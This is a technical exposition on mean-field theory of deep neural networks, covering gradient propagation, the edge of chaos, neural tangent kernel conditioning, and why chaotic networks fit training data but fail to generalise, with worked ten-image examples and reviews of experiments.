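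It nevertheless gives the right answer under fairly mild conditions. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) proves this for fully connected networks. *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) cites a later theorem by Yang, which covers gradient covariances and the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of gradient products that determines how a very wide network learns. The theorem also holds for convolutional and residual networks. The proof does not cover batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each neuron's values using the other examples in the training batch, because its derivative has a singularity at zero, but *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) still found excellent agreement with simulations.

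The theorem needs a last layer with random weights of mean zero. *Tensor Programs II* (2020) gives a counterexample without one. The network has two hidden layers with φ(z) = z², every neuron in the first hidden layer outputs 1, and the network's output is the average of the second layer's neurons. If W is the weight matrix between the layers, the gradient that reaches the first layer is 2WᵀW times a vector of ones. Its average would be 0 if the backward weights were independent of the forward weights, but it is 2 because each squared weight contributes a positive amount. Random last-layer weights would give these contributions random signs, making the average 0.

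Huang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Mean field theory for deep dropout networks*, did the calculation for linear networks without the assumption. Their loss was the squared output, so the gradient at the output depends on the forward signal. With no dropout (a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training), the exact squared gradient has an extra factor 1 + σ_w² + σ_w⁴ + …, which gains a term for every layer further back from the output. At σ_w² = 0.5 this factor settles at 2 within a few layers, after which each layer multiplies the squared gradient by χ₁, as in the simpler calculation. So a calculation that uses the assumption can be wrong about the gradient's size by a constant factor and still give the correct rate at which it changes with depth.

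For Gaussian weights, *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) links chaos to exploding gradients more directly, without relying on mean-field theory. A random matrix and its transpose stretch random vectors by the same factors. So if the gradient at the output has a random direction, its squared length on the way back varies across random networks in exactly the same way as the squared distance between two very similar inputs does on the way forward. This is true at any width.

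These results all describe the network before training. Once training changes the weights, the forward and backward signals become coupled. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the independence assumption amounts to setting two terms of the full theory to zero.

### Gradients in a 240-layer network

Schoenholz and colleagues tested the gradient recursion on random tanh networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons. They fed in MNIST images of handwritten digits, computed the cross-entropy loss and measured the size of the weight gradients in each layer, for σ_w² between 1 and 4. The gradients changed exponentially with depth over many orders of magnitude, vanishing in the ordered phase and exploding in the chaotic phase. The measured depth scales matched −1/ln χ₁ well, except close to the boundary between the phases.

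Schoenholz and colleagues attribute the mismatch near the edge mainly to finite width, and Caesar's calculations support this. In a tanh network of width 64 with σ_b² = 0.05, initialised exactly on the mean-field edge, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output is 0.08 times its value at the output. The gradient shrinks more as the ratio of depth to width grows. For networks of the size Schoenholz and colleagues used, the same formula predicts that about a quarter of the squared gradient remains over the full depth, so a measured depth scale cannot diverge at the edge as the theoretical one does.

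### The training runs

If training needs information to pass through the random network in both directions, these calculations limit the depth to not much more than ξ_c.

To test this limit, Schoenholz and colleagues trained tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers, weight variances from 1 to 4 and a bias variance of 0.05. These runs covered both phases, because the edge between them lies at σ_w² ≈ 1.76 for this bias variance, according to a polynomial fit by Bukva, de Gier and colleagues in *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023). Schoenholz and colleagues trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, and RMSProp, which also scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. They mapped training accuracy against depth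 and weight variance after 200 and 14,000 steps of SGD on MNIST, 2,000 steps of SGD on CIFAR-10 and 300 steps of RMSProp on MNIST.

In every map, the trainable region formed a peak around the edge and narrowed as depth increased. They drew curves over the first map from ξ_c to 6ξ_c, in steps of ξ_c, and found that networks trained when L was below about 6ξ_c, on both sides of the edge. The 6ξ_c curve also fitted the other maps, with no obvious dependence on the data, the training time or the method. Networks nearer to the edge trained faster.

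At a depth of 6ξ_c, the difference between the current correlation and c* has shrunk by a factor of e⁶, about 400. It is unclear why the limit for training is a factor of about 400 rather than 50 or 5,000, and Schoenholz and colleagues leave the question open.

The condition L < 6ξ_c requires χ₁ to be within about 6/L of 1, so deeper networks have to start closer to the edge. The allowed range is roughly 0.89 to 1.12 for 50 layers, 0.98 to 1.02 for 300 layers, and 0.994 to 1.006 for 1,000 layers.

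In the ordered phase, the correlation and the gradients have the same depth scale, so training results there cannot show which one limits trainable depth. The two scales differ in the chaotic phase. For the erf network, the correlation depth scale ξ_c is 9.7 layers, while the squared gradient grows by a factor of e every 5.6 layers. Schoenholz and colleagues argue that ξ_c sets the limit, based partly on experiments with dropout, which makes the two scales differ.

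### Later tests of the rule

Caesar's training runs can be used to test the factor of six in mean-field theory's depth limit, 6ξ_c, though they were not designed for that. He trained tanh networks of width 64 on MNIST for two epochs (passes through the training images), with a hundred networks for each setting and the learning rate chosen from three values. The table compares their average test accuracy with the 6ξ_c limit.

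| Initial variances | 6ξ_c | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ_w² = 1/3 | under 6 | 11% | 11% |
| σ_w² = 1, no biases | no limit | 94% | 71% |
| σ_w² = 2, no biases | about 130 | 94% | 57% |
| On the edge, small biases | no limit | 95% | 89% |

The networks in the first row do no better than guessing, as the rule predicts. The third row does not fit the rule. At σ_w² = 2, a network without biases is in the chaotic phase with ξ_c of about 22 layers, so 96 layers should be well within the trainable range. The networks are narrow and were trained for only two epochs, and more training might have helped. But if the limit depends on width and training time, it is not the universal constant that the original experiments suggested. Narrow layers also affect the second row, where the typical signal fades with depth even though ξ_c is infinite.

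Two other groups studied the edge, where ξ_c is infinite everywhere and the rule therefore predicts no depth limit. Bukva and colleagues trained tanh networks with 100 layers of 784 neurons on MNIST at many points along it. As the weight variance increased from small values, accuracy stayed equally good over a range and then fell fairly sharply. With a learning rate of 10⁻³, the drop came at σ_w² ≈ 2.5, and smaller learning rates moved it to much larger weight variances.

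Bukva and colleagues connect the drop to saturation. When the pre-activations have variance π²/12, or about 0.82, the outputs of tanh are spread as evenly as possible between −1 and 1. On the edge of chaos this happens at σ_w² = 2.00, σ_b² = 0.104. Beyond that point, more and more neurons sit at the flat ends of the curve, where gradients are tiny. The drop occurred near this point only at ordinary learning rates. They conclude that being on the edge is necessary but not sufficient for the best training.

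In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2025) trained tanh networks with 300 layers of 300 neurons for 10 epochs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, over a grid of weight and bias variances. Training worked best near σ_w² = 1 with very small biases. As the bias variance rose, the trainable region moved to larger weights and narrowed, and at σ_b² ≈ 0.006 the networks did not train on MNIST. At this depth, networks failed to train along most of the edge of chaos.

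They attribute this to ξ_q. A network may preserve the correlation between inputs but lose the information in each signal's size, which survives many layers only at the zero-bias end of the edge. To support this, they computed how strongly the final signal size responds to a change in weight variance. The weight variances where this response peaks correlate with the onset of trainability, at 98% on MNIST and 99% on CIFAR-10.

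This is suggestive, but the power law for similarity on the edge would also explain why training works best near zero bias. Differences between inputs fade as β/l on the edge, and β grows without limit as the biases go to zero. Finding the best training near zero bias therefore doesn't show which of the two kinds of information the networks needed.

It is also hard to reconcile with Schoenholz and colleagues' maps, in which networks of up to 300 layers trained close to the edge with a bias variance eight times larger. Width, training time and learning rate could each explain the difference. Learning rate seems the most likely explanation, because changing it moved the drop so far in Bukva and colleagues' runs.

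In *Revisiting Deep Information Propagation*, D'Inverno, Hu and colleagues (2025) mapped where signals survive in untrained networks. They passed two random inputs through erf networks with 1,000 layers, varied σ_w and σ_b over a grid of a million points, and recorded the squared distance between the two signals in the last 20 layers. At width 1,000, the map has the two expected phases, and the boundary between them is the same for fully connected and convolutional networks.

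At width 100 the boundary breaks up, and zooming in reveals more and more detail, as with a coastline. Its dimension describes how quickly the number of boxes needed to cover it grows as the boxes shrink. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2, while the boundary for fully connected networks had a measured dimension of about 1.85.

They found the same thing in the backward pass. They fed in one input, defined two random loss functions on the output, and measured how far apart the two gradients were at the first layer. For networks with 400 layers of 50 neurons, the region where gradients stay distinct has a boundary of dimension about 1.6.

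The maps show that in these networks, which are eight to ten times deeper than they are wide, a tiny change in the variances can determine whether two inputs merge, so a smooth curve such as L = 6ξ_c can describe only the general trend. The maps do not measure training directly, but D'Inverno and colleagues point to earlier work that found similarly ragged boundaries between stable and divergent training as the learning rate varied.

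They also compared pairs of independent inputs with pairs that differed by one part in 100,000. After 10 layers, the close pairs were still close and the independent pairs were still apart. After 1,000 layers, the two kinds of pair were indistinguishable, since all pairs had merged in the ordered phase and all were far apart in the chaotic phase. They recommend using moderate depth and initialising near the boundary between the phases.

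### A puzzle on the chaotic side

A very deep ordered network does not train because its last layers represent all inputs identically and its early layers get no gradient. In a chaotic network, by contrast, even near-duplicate inputs end up far apart, so a last layer should be able to attach any label to any training image, and the gradients are large. Information about which inputs resembled each other fades over ξ_c layers, but the network needs it only to classify new images correctly, not to fit the training images.

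And yet in Schoenholz and colleagues' experiments, chaotic networks deeper than a few ξ_c did not fit their training data at all.

The learning rate is the most obvious possible cause. A coarse search from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², in steps of a factor of 10, led to rates of 10⁻³ for SGD up to about 200 layers, 10⁻⁴ for deeper networks and 10⁻⁵ for RMSProp. These rates depend on depth but not on the weight variance, so ordered and chaotic networks with the same number of layers trained at the same rate. In the chaotic erf network, gradients 100 layers below the output are more than 7,000 times as large as those at the output, so a step that suits the last layer is far too large for the first.

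## Why would a chaotic network fit its training data quickly and fail on new data?

The learning rate helps explain why the chaotic networks in those experiments failed. Xiao and colleagues used a single matrix to predict how gradient descent trains very wide networks as they get deeper. In the chaotic phase, it can fit any set of training labels in a few steps, but only if the learning rate shrinks exponentially with depth, and this training barely changes the network's output on new inputs. In the ordered phase, training takes exponentially many steps, but its results carry over to new inputs.

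### A kernel made of gradients

Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x, and let θ₁, θ₂, … be its trainable numbers. Take one step of gradient descent on a single training example x′ with label y′, using half the squared error as the loss. Each θ moves by −η (f(x′) − y′) ∂f(x′)/∂θ, where η is the learning rate. These moves also change the output for every other input x, by approximately

−η Θ(x, x′) (f(x′) − y′), where Θ(x, x′) = Σ ∂f(x)/∂θ · ∂f(x′)/∂θ

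and the sum runs over all the trainable numbers. Θ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It measures how much a correction on one input changes the output on another. The trade-off between fitting and generalising is already visible in its two extremes. If Θ(x, x′) is as large as Θ(x′, x′), every correction for x′ shifts the output for x by the same amount, so the network can hardly learn to give the two inputs different answers. If Θ(x, x′) is zero, the network can memorise x′ perfectly without changing its answer for x at all.

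In an ordinary network Θ changes during training because the gradients change, but in the infinite-width limit it stays fixed. Each weight then moves by a vanishing amount, though the many weights together still change the output. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that the change in Θ shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N if the learning rate stays below a threshold. They also trained 100 tanh networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons and found that the mean and spread of the outputs followed the fixed-kernel formulas throughout training. Because these networks had only three hidden layers, the experiment supports the theory of wide networks more than its predictions about deep ones.

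The numbers below are for networks in which each weight is σ_w/√N times a trainable number that starts as a standard Gaussian, and each bias is σ_b times such a number. The network at initialisation is the same as before, but the learning rate is on a different scale. Lee and colleagues show that a network whose weights are trained directly needs a learning rate smaller by roughly a factor of N.

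### Building the kernel layer by layer

The last layer's own weights and biases contribute to Θ the average product of the two inputs' pre-activations, q_ab. This follows from the layer equation, because the derivative with respect to a weight is proportional to the output φ(z) of the neuron that feeds it. The parameters of all the earlier layers act through the layers above them, and the chain rule multiplies their contribution by f′(c), the slope of the correlation map, for each layer. So

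Θˡ⁺¹(a, b) = q_abˡ⁺¹ + f′(cˡ) Θˡ(a, b)

with Θ¹ = q_ab¹. The backward recursion for pairs of training examples had the same factor f′(c).

For an input paired with itself, c is 1 and the factor is χ₁. If the signal size is q* in every layer, the diagonal entry is

Θˡ(a, a) = q*(1 + χ₁ + χ₁² + … + χ₁ˡ⁻¹)

The 1 in the sum comes from the last layer and the χ₁ˡ⁻¹ from the first. In the chaotic erf network, with 20 layers, the sum is 177, and the first five layers supply 61% of it. When gradients explode, then, most of the learning would take place in the first layers. In the ordered erf network, the sum is 3.16, and the last five layers supply 85% of it.

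In the chaotic phase, the entries for pairs of different inputs converge to the finite value c*q*/(1 − χ_c*), which is 2.37 in the example. The factor f′(c) settles at χ_c*, the slope of the correlation map at c*. This slope is 0.902, and because it is below 1, the contributions of early layers fade. A pair with correlation 0.6 in the first layer still has an entry of 3.9 at layer 20, but the diagonal entry is 45 times as large by then.

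### From the kernel to the number of steps

Suppose there are m training points. The kernel between them is an m × m matrix, Θ_train, and a fixed matrix makes gradient descent easy to solve. Write the errors on the training points as a mixture of the matrix's eigenvectors, which are patterns of error that the matrix only rescales. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by

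1 − ηλ

If ηλ is above 2, this factor is below −1, so the error changes sign and grows at every step. The largest stable learning rate is therefore about 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. At that rate, the error along the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is multiplied by about 1 − 2/κ per step, where κ = λ_max/λ_min is the condition number. The number of steps needed grows in proportion to κ, which is why Xiao and colleagues use κ to measure trainability.

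Lee and colleagues' threshold is slightly lower, at 2/(λ_min + λ_max). At that learning rate, the fastest and slowest patterns shrink equally quickly, and each step multiplies their size by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

Training also changes the output on new inputs. Over many random initialisations, the outputs of untrained networks average to zero. The average output of fully trained networks on new inputs is

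Θ_new,train Θ_train⁻¹ Y

where Y holds the training labels and Θ_new,train holds the kernel between new and training inputs. The matrix in front of Y is the mean predictor. It turns the labels into predictions, and how well it does so depends on whether its entries still differ from one training point to another.

### Ten training images

Ten training images, five labelled +1 and five labelled −1, are enough to follow both quantities through the three erf networks. In the first layer, two images with the same label have correlation 0.8 and two with different labels have correlation 0.6. A new image from the +1 class has correlation 0.8 there with each +1 training image and 0.6 with each −1 training image.

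The kernel then has three distinct entries at each depth: p on the diagonal, s for a pair from the same class and d for a pair from different classes. The vector of labels is an eigenvector, with eigenvalue p + 4s − 5d. The kernel between the new image and the training images, multiplied by the labels, gives 5s − 5d. The average prediction for the new image is therefore

5(s − d) / [(p − s) + 5(s − d)]

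and the right answer is 1. The condition number is (p + 4s + 5d)/(p − s). Iterating the recursions gives:

| Layers | κ, ordered | κ, edge | κ, chaotic | Prediction, ordered | Prediction, edge | Prediction, chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 62 | 18 | 11 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 216 | 13 | 3.8 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 4,500 | 9.3 | 1.3 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
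| 40 | 4.2 million | 7.5 | 1.005 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.0006 |

Suppose each network has 20 layers and trains at the threshold learning rate that Lee and colleagues give for it. The slowest part of the training error then takes about 10,300 steps to fall a hundredfold in the ordered network, 22 steps in the network at the edge of chaos, and 3 in the chaotic network.

Xiao and colleagues compare the network's kernel to a simpler one, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/h), in which the bandwidth h sets how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. With a huge bandwidth, every entry of the kernel matrix is close to 1, so telling two inputs apart means amplifying tiny differences. With a tiny bandwidth, every entry off the diagonal is close to 0 and the matrix is almost the identity. Fitting the training set is then trivial, but no training point has any influence beyond itself. Increasing depth acts like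 widening the bandwidth in the ordered phase and narrowing it in the chaotic phase.

### The ordered phase

When χ₁ is below 1, every entry of the kernel converges to p* = q*/(1 − χ₁), which is 3.16 in the example. The limiting matrix is constant, so its only nonzero eigenvalue is mp*, and the corresponding eigenvector is the pattern in which all the outputs move together.

At finite depth those eigenvalues are small but not zero, and their size follows from the recursion. The difference between two inputs has shrunk to about χ₁ᵏ by layer k, and the remaining l − k layers shrink its effect by another factor of χ₁ˡ⁻ᵏ. Each of the l layers therefore contributes about χ₁ˡ, so the small eigenvalues are of order lχ₁ˡ. The condition number grows exponentially with depth, like 1/(lχ₁ˡ). Apart from the factor l, its depth scale is the same as the correlation's, −1/ln χ₁, or 2.6 layers in the example.

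In ordered networks, the mean predictor still depends on the data as depth grows because it is a ratio. In the ten-image formula, s − d and p − s both shrink like lχ₁ˡ, so this factor cancels and the prediction converges to a value that depends on which images are similar. Xiao and colleagues prove the general result by writing the kernel as a constant matrix plus lχ₁ˡ times a data-dependent matrix, and showing that the mean predictor has a finite, data-dependent limit. They conclude that ordered networks should generalise whenever they can be trained.

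The 40-layer ordered network would reach the prediction of 0.78 only at the end of training, which is very slow. Gradient descent at its largest stable rate takes nearly half a million steps to close 63% of the gap between the starting outputs and the labels. Adding just 0.001 to the diagonal of Θ_train, a standard way to regularise a kernel method, also lowers the prediction from 0.78 to 0.025. By 60 layers, p and s differ by less than the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic.

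### The chaotic phase

When χ₁ > 1, the kernel's diagonal entries grow like χ₁ˡ while the others stay finite. The kernel divided by its diagonal therefore tends to the identity matrix, and κ tends to 1. In this limit, training shrinks all patterns of error, including arbitrary ones, at the same rate. In the ten-image example, κ is 11 at five layers and below 1.4 by 20 layers.

The two parts of the mean predictor behave in opposite ways. Its numerator, the kernel between new and training inputs, never includes a diagonal entry, so it stays finite. Its denominator contains the diagonal and grows like χ₁ˡ. Even the finite numerator is mostly useless, because its entries all converge to the same value, and what remains of the differences between them is of order lχ_c*ˡ. With balanced labels, only these differences affect the prediction, which therefore decays like

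l (χ_c*/χ₁)ˡ

If we ignore the slowly varying factor l, the depth scale of this decay is ξ_* = 1/ln(χ₁/χ_c*). In the erf network it is 1/ln(1.196/0.902), or about 3.5 layers. This is much shorter than the 9.7 layers over which the correlation settles, because the resemblances between inputs fade while the growing diagonal shrinks what is left of them. Between 20 and 40 layers the prediction in the table falls by a factor of about 140, which matches the full formula, including l.

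Chaotic networks perform worst on new data under the conditions where, in theory, training is easiest. Xiao and colleagues compare them to hash functions, which assign unrelated codes to similar inputs.

### The edge between the phases

On the edge of chaos, each layer adds q* to the kernel's diagonal entries, so they equal lq* at depth l. The off-diagonal entries grow at a third of that rate. Divided by lq*, the kernel for m training images tends to a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 1/3 everywhere else. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is (m + 2)/3 and the others are 2/3, so the condition number κ converges to (m + 2)/2, which is 6 for ten images. Xiao and colleagues computed exact kernels for erf networks with 12 and 20 inputs and found that κ converged to this value.

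This limit no longer depends on depth but does depend on the size of the training set, and is 501 for 1,000 images. The only large eigenvalue belongs to the pattern in which all outputs move together, which balanced labels do not contain. It still slows training because it caps the learning rate for all the other patterns.

How fast κ approaches its limit depends on the activation function. In *MLPs at the EOC*, Terjék and González-Sánchez (2025) showed that b²/(a² + b²) determines the rate for functions of the form a·s + b|s| at the edge of chaos. This ratio is 1/2 for ReLU and 1 for the absolute value, so the absolute value does better on this measure.

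Predictions also decay at the edge of chaos, but only as 1/l, where l is the depth. In the ten-image formula, s − d levels off at a constant while p − s grows as 2l/3. At 1,000 layers, the average prediction would still be about 0.02, whereas in the chaotic network it would be effectively zero. Xiao and colleagues use this slow decay to explain how networks with thousands of layers, initialised at the edge, could still generalise.

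Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, found that the kernel divided by network depth converges at a slightly slower rate, log(l)/l. The two results are compatible. The logarithm comes from the next term in the expansion of the correlation map and, to leading order, shifts every off-diagonal entry of the kernel equally, so balanced labels cancel it.

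### A parallel derivation

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusion independently in *Order and Chaos*. They fix the signal size at 1, set the bias variance to β² and the weight variance to 1 − β², and divide each entry of the kernel by the square root of the product of the two matching diagonal entries, so that the result behaves like a correlation. Their characteristic value, (1 − β²)E[φ′(Z)²], is the stretch factor χ₁ in this setting.

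Their theorem states that if this value r is below 1, the normalised kernel at depth L is at least 1 − CLr^L for some constant C, so it converges to 1 for every pair of inputs. If r is above 1, the normalised kernel for any two distinct inputs (other than exact opposites) shrinks exponentially to zero, which leaves 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. In the 20-layer erf networks, the normalised kernel entry for two images of the same class is 0.998 in the ordered phase and 0.04 in the chaotic phase. Jacot and colleagues conclude that extreme order slows training and extreme chaos limits generalisation.

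Hayou and colleagues interpret the chaotic phase differently. They prove that the matrix entries for distinct inputs converge exponentially fast to a constant in either phase, and infer that the matrix becomes degenerate and training fails in both. This is right for the ordered phase, but in the chaotic phase it overlooks the diagonal, which diverges and makes the matrix easier to invert. The two groups still expect the same test results, because a network that has memorised its training set and one that has learned nothing both perform at chance on new images.

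### "Faster" only at a tiny learning rate

The chaotic network needs three steps at 20 layers because each network in the comparison gets its own best learning rate. For the ten images, the largest stable rates are:

| Layers | Ordered | Edge | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| 40 | 0.063 | 0.011 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 0.063 | 0.005 | 0.000000007 |

In the ordered phase, λ_max converges to mp*, so the learning rate hardly changes with depth. On the edge of chaos, λ_max grows in proportion to the depth l, so the learning rate has to fall as 1/l. In the chaotic phase, λ_max grows like χ₁ˡ, so the learning rate has to fall as χ₁⁻ˡ.

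At a learning rate of 0.01, the 40-layer edge network trains without trouble, while the ordered network is stable but makes almost no progress. In the chaotic network, ηλ_max is 65, so the error component corresponding to λ_max is multiplied by −64 at every step and the loss explodes immediately. Even with 20 layers, the chaotic network's error grows by about 24% per step at this rate.

Too large a learning rate would explain why Schoenholz and colleagues could not train some chaotic networks. If the same rate is used at every weight variance, one that suits networks near the edge of chaos is too large for chaotic networks by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of layers. The 6ξ_c boundary may therefore partly reflect the learning rate rather than a limit on what chaotic networks can fit. This explanation is uncertain because the formulas assume a squared-error loss and very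 wide layers, while Schoenholz and colleagues used a cross-entropy loss. The fixed-kernel description also breaks down above the stable learning rate, so it can predict that training becomes unstable but not where the network ends up.

A chaotic network fits its training data easily in the sense that it needs few steps, although each step moves the weights by an extremely small amount. The gradients are so large that these small changes are enough to bring every training output to its label.

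### Why a small average output ruins accuracy

If the right answer is +1 and a classifier outputs 0.0006, its prediction is still correct because the sign is right. So it is not obvious why predictions that shrink to zero should be wrong.

The trouble is that 0.0006 is an average over many random initialisations, and anyone who trains a single network gets one draw. For a fully trained wide network, the output on a new input x is

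f₀(x) + P (Y − f₀(X))

where f₀ is the output before training, X stands for the training inputs and P is the mean predictor. Training adds a correction to the initial random output, and P determines how much of what happened on the training inputs carries over to x. In a deep chaotic network P is almost zero. The trained network then gives the same output on x as it did before training, which is a random number with variance q*.

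Lee and colleagues' formula for the spread of the outputs makes this concrete. The table applies it to the ten-image example at 20 layers:

| | Average output | Standard deviation | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 0.77 | 0.01 | nearly 100% |
| Edge | 0.47 | 0.33 | 93% |
| Chaotic | 0.08 | 0.92 | 54% |

A chaotic network with ten layers has a 73% chance of getting the sign right, and one with 40 layers has a 50% chance, which is no better than guessing. Averaging the outputs of many trained networks would recover the sign, but at 40 layers it would take nearly three million networks just to make the average as large as its standard error.

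*Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2022) studies this average over infinitely many networks and shows that its sign can be informative even as its size goes to zero. For bias-free networks, the outcome depends on E[φ(Z)] and E[φ′(Z)], where Z is a standard Gaussian. If both are zero, an infinitely deep network gives each new input the label of the nearest training point. If only E[φ(Z)] is zero, the network takes a vote in which each training point is weighted in proportion to 1/(distance)^α, up to a bounded factor. When α equals the dimension of the data, the error rate of this vote approaches the lowest possible as the training set grows, and the paper constructs activation functions that achieve this.

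Ordinary S-shaped activation functions fall well short. Bias-free erf with q* = 1 belongs to the second case, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues' formula gives it an α of about 0.9. With an α this small, nearby points get hardly more weight than distant ones when the data have hundreds of dimensions. Their result therefore qualifies the claim that deep chaotic networks cannot classify, but it applies to specially designed activation functions and to an average that nobody computes by training networks.

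If E[φ(Z)] is not zero, both ordered and chaotic networks end up taking a majority vote, giving every new input whichever label is more common in the training set. This seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues' finding that predictions in the ordered phase still depend on the data, but the two results come from taking two limits in different orders. Radhakrishnan and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal and let it go to zero only after the depth has gone to infinity, so it is much larger than the differences of order lχ₁ˡ on which the ordered predictor relies.

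### Why the labels have to be centred

Majority voting also explains why the derivation assumes centred labels, meaning as many +1s as −1s (or, with more than two classes, label values that average zero for each class). In a deep chaotic network, the kernel entries between a new input and the training set are all close to the same constant. When the entries are multiplied by the labels and summed, the constant part contributes the constant times the sum of the labels, which is zero if the labels are balanced, so only the small differences between the entries are left.

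If the labels are not centred, the constant part of the prediction survives and gives every new input the same answer. Xiao and colleagues note that without centring the labels, and without scaling all inputs to the same size, predictions shrink only like χ₁⁻ˡ, more slowly than l(χ_c*/χ₁)ˡ. The larger output is not an improvement, because the part that decays more slowly contains no information about the input and dominates more as the network gets deeper.

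In the 40-layer chaotic network, s is 3.6 and d is 2.8. If one class has five training examples and the other has seven or more, the average prediction for a new image from the smaller class therefore has the wrong sign. As depth increases, s and d converge, and in the limit a single extra example in one class decides every prediction.

### How far the fixed kernel can be trusted

The theory above describes networks so wide that the kernel stays fixed. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) confirms that, for erf and ReLU networks, the kernel is well conditioned in the chaotic phase and close to degenerate in the ordered phase. But in its experiments, chaotic networks behaved as the theory predicts only when their depth was a negligible fraction of their width.

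Hayou and colleagues compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent on MNIST with fixed-kernel training, which replaces the network with its linear approximation around the starting weights. With three layers, both methods worked for every initialisation they tried. With 30 layers, both worked on the edge and failed away from it. With 300 layers, fixed-kernel training failed even on the edge, with accuracy around 10%, while ordinary training still learned. So real networks on the edge can learn at depths where the fixed kernel fails, and the 1/l decay of predictions overstates how much they lose. The experiment did not separate the ordered phase from the chaotic phase, so it cannot show whether ordinary training also succeeds in chaotic networks where fixed-kernel training fails.

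The result that predictions collapse also assumes a fixed training set and unlimited training. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) study infinitely wide ReLU networks as depth, training time and the number of examples grow together. They prove that, with suitable scaling, the output stays well behaved and still depends on the data. Depth must grow much more slowly than the dataset, so the earlier conclusion still holds for a very deep network trained on a small dataset.

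## Do trained networks show the trade-off?

Wide networks trained at low learning rates do show the trade-off. Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks in both phases, and those deep in the chaotic phase fitted every training image but did no better than guessing on new ones. It is less clear what happens in networks trained in the usual way, which are narrower, use larger learning rates and change their kernel as they learn.

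### Perfect training accuracy, chance test accuracy

In a convolutional network, each neuron takes input from a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same weights to every patch. The networks in this experiment ended in a flattened readout, a fully connected layer that gives each image position its own weights. With this readout, a very deep and wide convolutional network has almost the same kernel as a fully connected one, so the same formulas for the condition number and the mean predictor apply.

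Xiao and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images using SGD with a batch size of 256. They used 400 combinations of 20 weight variances and 20 depths. They set each network's learning rate to one tenth of its theoretical maximum, 2/λ_max, so the deeper chaotic networks trained at exponentially smaller rates.

Deep in the chaotic phase, training accuracy was perfect and test accuracy was about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth but generalisation was better. The theoretical depth scale −1/ln χ₁ marked the limit of training in the ordered phase, and ξ_* marked the limit of generalisation in the chaotic phase.

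Chaotic networks of similar depth had failed to fit their training data in Schoenholz and colleagues' experiments, where the learning rate did not depend on the weight variance. The new result suggests that the learning rate was at least part of the reason. It is not proof, because the architecture was different and 1,000 images are much easier to memorise than the full training set of 50,000.

In a separate experiment, Xiao and colleagues tested the learning-rate formula by training fully connected networks of depth 10 with several weight variances, at learning rates equal to ρ times the theoretical maximum. Training failed once ρ exceeded 2, which they describe as the predicted threshold. But they define the maximum as 2/λ_max, which would put the threshold at ρ = 1. These agree only if ρ measures the learning rate in units of 1/λ_max. Because all the networks had ten layers, the experiment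 tests how the maximum learning rate varies with weight variance, but not whether it falls exponentially with depth.

They also repeated the 20 by 20 grid with fully connected networks and 16,000 CIFAR-10 images, which shows that the experiment does not depend on convolution or a tiny training set.

The remaining checks used exact formulas for infinitely wide networks instead of training. Using 8,000 images, Xiao and colleagues computed test accuracy at nine bias variances between 0.2 and 1.8, with 1,000 combinations of depth (up to 100 layers) and weight variance for each. The predicted depth scales held across this range. These calculations cover far more settings than the training runs but assume the fixed kernel, so they cannot show whether real networks follow it.

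Comparing gradient descent with Bayesian inference helps to explain why chaotic networks generalise so badly. Bayesian inference conditions the distribution of random networks on the training labels and averages their predictions. For wide networks, this gives the same formula as the mean predictor, with the average products q_ab in place of the kernel Θ. In the chaotic phase, the Bayesian predictor works at greater depths than gradient descent, because its predictions fade over ξ_c (9.7 layers in the erf example) rather than ξ_* (3.5 layers). The last layers therefore still hold some usable information about which images are similar at depths where gradient descent no longer benefits from it. Gradient descent does worse because the exploding gradients of the early layers inflate the diagonal of Θ.

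### How much would more data help?

The ten-image example can be extended to m training images, half from each class, with the same correlations as before. With p, s and d again standing for the diagonal, same-class and different-class entries of the kernel, the average prediction for a new image becomes

(m/2)(s − d) / [(p − s) + (m/2)(s − d)]

The right answer is still 1. The prediction reaches one half when m = 2(p − s)/(s − d). In the chaotic erf network, this takes a little over 100 images with 20 layers, about 16,000 with 40 layers, and about three million with 60 layers. A training set ten times larger therefore allows only about nine more layers.

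This calculation makes the network look better than it would on real photographs, which do not fall into two groups with fixed correlations. But it shows that the collapse is relative to the size of the data set, and it agrees with St-Arnaud and colleagues' condition that depth must grow much more slowly than the number of examples.

In the fixed-kernel theory, longer training does not help a chaotic network, because the mean predictor already describes the end of training and the network reaches that point in a few steps. If longer training or more data helps chaotic networks in a way this theory does not predict, the kernel must be changing.

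### Networks with exploding gradients that still trained

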